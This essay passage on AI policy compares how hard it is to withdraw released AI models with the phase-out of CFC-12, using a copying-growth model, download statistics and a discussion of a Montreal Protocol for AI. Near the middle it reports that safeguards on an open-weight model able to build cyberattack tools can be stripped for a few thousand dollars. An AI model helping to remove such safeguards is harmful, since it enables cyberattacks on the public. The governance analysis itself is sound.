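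In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) reads the report as a warning that removing the models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. But in their foreword, the chairmen give years and billions for the earlier hardware, and "months of work" for replacing AI models that companies have adapted and built into other products. They add that such models are far harder to trace than equipment, because a company can rename one and pass it on without disclosing its origin.

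Airbnb, for example, uses customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, in an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer exchanges a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The models run on computers in the United States, and Airbnb had not paid Alibaba. Alibaba therefore could not withdraw them, and a government that wanted to remove them would have to deal with each user separately.

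Customers also come to depend on hosted models. On OpenAI's developer forum in 2026, one customer feared that losing an image model would spoil the look of a game, and another asked to keep a set of familiar voices. A replacement may be better on average and still break a product tuned to the old model's behavior. OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests through both models and compare the results before switching, which takes time.

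David Collingridge described the general problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a new technology, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Millions of refrigerators, for example, needed CFC-12 by the time anyone had reason to object to it. Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve the problem and recommended choices that are easy to reverse. For a company using AI, that would mean keeping the model separate from the rest of its software and testing a replacement before it needs one.

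Data centres last longer than any model in them. In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected the company to spend trillions of dollars on them, as Roytburg reports. Once a company has paid for a building and its chips, it earns more by using them than by leaving them idle, so it has a reason to oppose rules that would reduce the use of AI in general. This makes it hard to use less AI, but it hardly slows the replacement of one faulty model, because the same chips can run a corrected model the next day. A refrigerator designed for CFC-12, by contrast, usually needed new parts or a carefully matched substitute.

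### The mathematics of copying

Once emissions stop, the amount of CFC-12 in the air can only fall, by about 1 percent a year. The number of copies of an AI model follows a different equation:

dN/dt = (c − r)N

N is the number of copies in use. The copying rate c is the number of new copies that people make each year for every existing one, and the retirement rate r is the share that they stop using each year. If both rates stay constant, the solution is

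N(t) = N(0) × e^((c − r)t)

CFCs came from factories and equipment, and the gas already in the air did not produce more, but any copy of a model can be copied again. When the developer stops distributing the model, the copying rate c falls, but not to zero. If c is still larger than the removal rate r, the number of copies keeps growing after everyone knows about the harm, and doubles every ln 2/(c − r) years.

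The table uses invented rates and starts with 10,000 copies in use when someone discovers the harm. The last row treats CFC-12 in the same way, starting with 10,000 units of gas.

| What happens next | c | r | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody acts | 0.5 | 0.3 | 27,200 | 73,900 |
| The main site removes the model | 0.2 | 0.3 | 6,100 | 3,700 |
| The site removes it and users get a good replacement | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1,400 | 180 |
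| CFC-12, no further emissions | 0 | 0.01 | 9,500 | 9,000 |

A harmful model could spread widely or fade much faster than a CFC, depending on what people do.

Real copying rates do not stay constant for ten years. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, studied how many fine-tuned versions people make of a model, using a formula that other researchers had developed for citations of scientific papers. The number of versions made within t months of release is

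F(t) = e^(λ × Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1

Here λ measures how attractive the model is, μ how soon interest peaks, and σ how slowly it fades. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1, so the total number of versions levels off at e^λ − 1, or about 147 when λ = 5. The formula fitted most models well, but it produced absurd parameter values for a minority with sudden surges.

The pattern suggests that c also falls as a model ages, although fine-tuned versions are not the same as copies. Suppose c starts at 0.5 and shrinks by 39 percent a year, while r stays at 0.3. The 10,000 copies then increase to about 11,000 one year after discovery and fall to about 5,600 after five years.

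The equation also leaves out how much each copy is used. One copy behind a popular service can reach millions of people, while a thousand others sit unused on hard drives. Unlike a few remaining tonnes of CFC-12, which do very little damage, a single surviving file is enough to start the copying again.

### Do old models matter?

Critics of the comparison can point out that people abandon old models without being ordered to. Few users still chose GPT-4o by early 2026, and downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 have apparently been falling.

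That argument is good for ordinary use but weaker for abuse. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, only about a month after version 1.5, and filtered sexual images out of its training data. Version 1 nevertheless became the dominant tool for making intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025). People who want what the filter removes have a reason to keep the old model. Older models can also stay popular for other uses. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that no model released in 2026 had reached the site's 25 most downloaded by August, though older models have a head start if the ranking counts all past downloads.

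Computing power is a better constraint. A model on a disk does nothing until someone runs it, and running a large one takes a lot of hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. That fits on an inexpensive drive, but holding it in the fast memory of graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each would take 84 cards. Storing the parameters less precisely, at half a byte each, would reduce that to 21. Most people who wanted to use such a model would have to rent computers, and a government could require rental companies to refuse to run certain models.

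This constraint hardly applies to small models, because one graphics card is enough even for fine-tuning them. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads from Hugging Face, according to The AI Wire. Rental companies also do not always screen the models they run. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of the prohibited models in their study on two commercial services, nearly all of them on one. Users of that service don't need their own hardware, but a regulator could identify the company to contact.

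### How much harm does one more copy add?

A model that can't be withdrawn after its release may still add little to what people could already do. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that an open model should be judged by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of closed models and existing tools such as search engines. If ten similar models are available, deleting one does almost nothing to reduce the risk.

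Wang and colleagues' tests give this some support. They used another AI model to rate the harmfulness of images from 1 to 5. Images from the general-purpose original models averaged 3.07. Images from the specialised models, on the subjects their makers had advertised, averaged only a little higher, at 3.42, or 3.49 with the makers' suggested keywords. The comparison is loose, since the original models were tested with prompts on every subject, and it does not measure the particular harm of imitating a real person.

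The effort needed to cause harm also matters. People could fake intimate photographs with editing software long before 2022, but each one took skill and time. A model that trains on 20 pictures in 15 minutes and can then make any number of images lets people with no skill do this on a large scale.

Marginal risk also changes over time. The House committees cite an American developer's finding in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools at about the level of Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release. The committees add that anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Copies of such a model add a lot of risk when it first appears, because other models at that level are restricted,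 but they add little once several open models can do the same.

A series of releases can do great damage even if each one looks harmless next to the one before. CFCs damaged the ozone layer in a similar way, although no single factory's output would have made a visible difference. The marginal-risk argument is a good reason not to spend much effort chasing old copies of a model that others have overtaken, but it gives little support for releasing the first model with a new dangerous ability.

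### Unused downloads and CFC banks

Downloaded models that nobody is running somewhat resemble the CFCs still sealed in old foam and refrigerators. Both are left over from earlier production, nobody has a complete list of them, and rules on new production do not remove them.

Unlike a CFC bank, which leaks by itself, a stored model does no harm until somebody chooses to run it. The bank also empties as it leaks, which limits the total damage, but running a model does not use it up. An image model saved in 2022 can go on producing images for as long as someone keeps the file and has software that can read it.

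Destroying part of a CFC bank always prevents some emissions, because the destroyed CFCs can no longer leak. Deleting a copy of an AI model prevents harm only if the person who would have used it cannot easily find another copy, so deleting 90 percent of the copies of a popular model might not prevent any harm.

However, few stored models are heavily used. Hugging Face (2026) reports that about half of the models on its site have fewer than 200 downloads in total, and that the 200 most popular account for 49.6 percent of all downloads. An inventory of heavily used models would be much shorter than an inventory of foam in buildings. But it would miss rare models with dangerous abilities, which may have few downloads but very determined users.

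### A Montreal Protocol for AI

The success of the Montreal Protocol has made it an attractive precedent. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants an international halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems, cites it as evidence that countries can agree to restrict a profitable technology. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, proposes an organisation that would certify countries' AI rules. Members could refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The proposal is modelled on the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering, but it resembles the Montreal Protocol, which also restricts trade with countries outside the treaty in the gases it controls. Those restrictions gave governments a strong reason to join.

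Some of the conditions that helped in 1987 also exist for AI. A few companies make the most advanced chips and train the largest models, much as a few chemical companies made most CFCs. An AI treaty could also begin with weak limits and tighten them as evidence came in, the way governments tightened the limits on CFCs in London and Copenhagen.

There are serious objections to using the Montreal Protocol as a model for AI. The Protocol lists gases that a chemist can identify in a sample, but there is no agreed list of dangerous AI abilities, and a computing threshold like California's misses dangerous smaller models. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes for CFCs. A developer can replace a flattering model with a more honest one, but if the danger comes from the ability itself, such as finding ways into other people's computers, a safe substitute would lack the ability that customers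 and armies want. A country might also gain a military advantage by secretly training a powerful model, whereas secret CFC production only provided some cheap foam, so rivals would need much better verification before they agreed to stop.

Verification would also be harder for AI. A station in Hawaii could detect emissions from illegal CFC-11 production in Asia, but a training run leaves no such trace in the air. Inspectors would have to track chips, electricity use and large data centres, which are at least difficult to hide. Copying a finished model would be harder to detect because it takes only a disk.

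A treaty of this kind could plausibly control the training of new large models, and perhaps the release of their parameters. It would do little about models already on people's computers. The Montreal Protocol also does little about CFCs in old products, but the atmosphere slowly removes the CFCs that escape.
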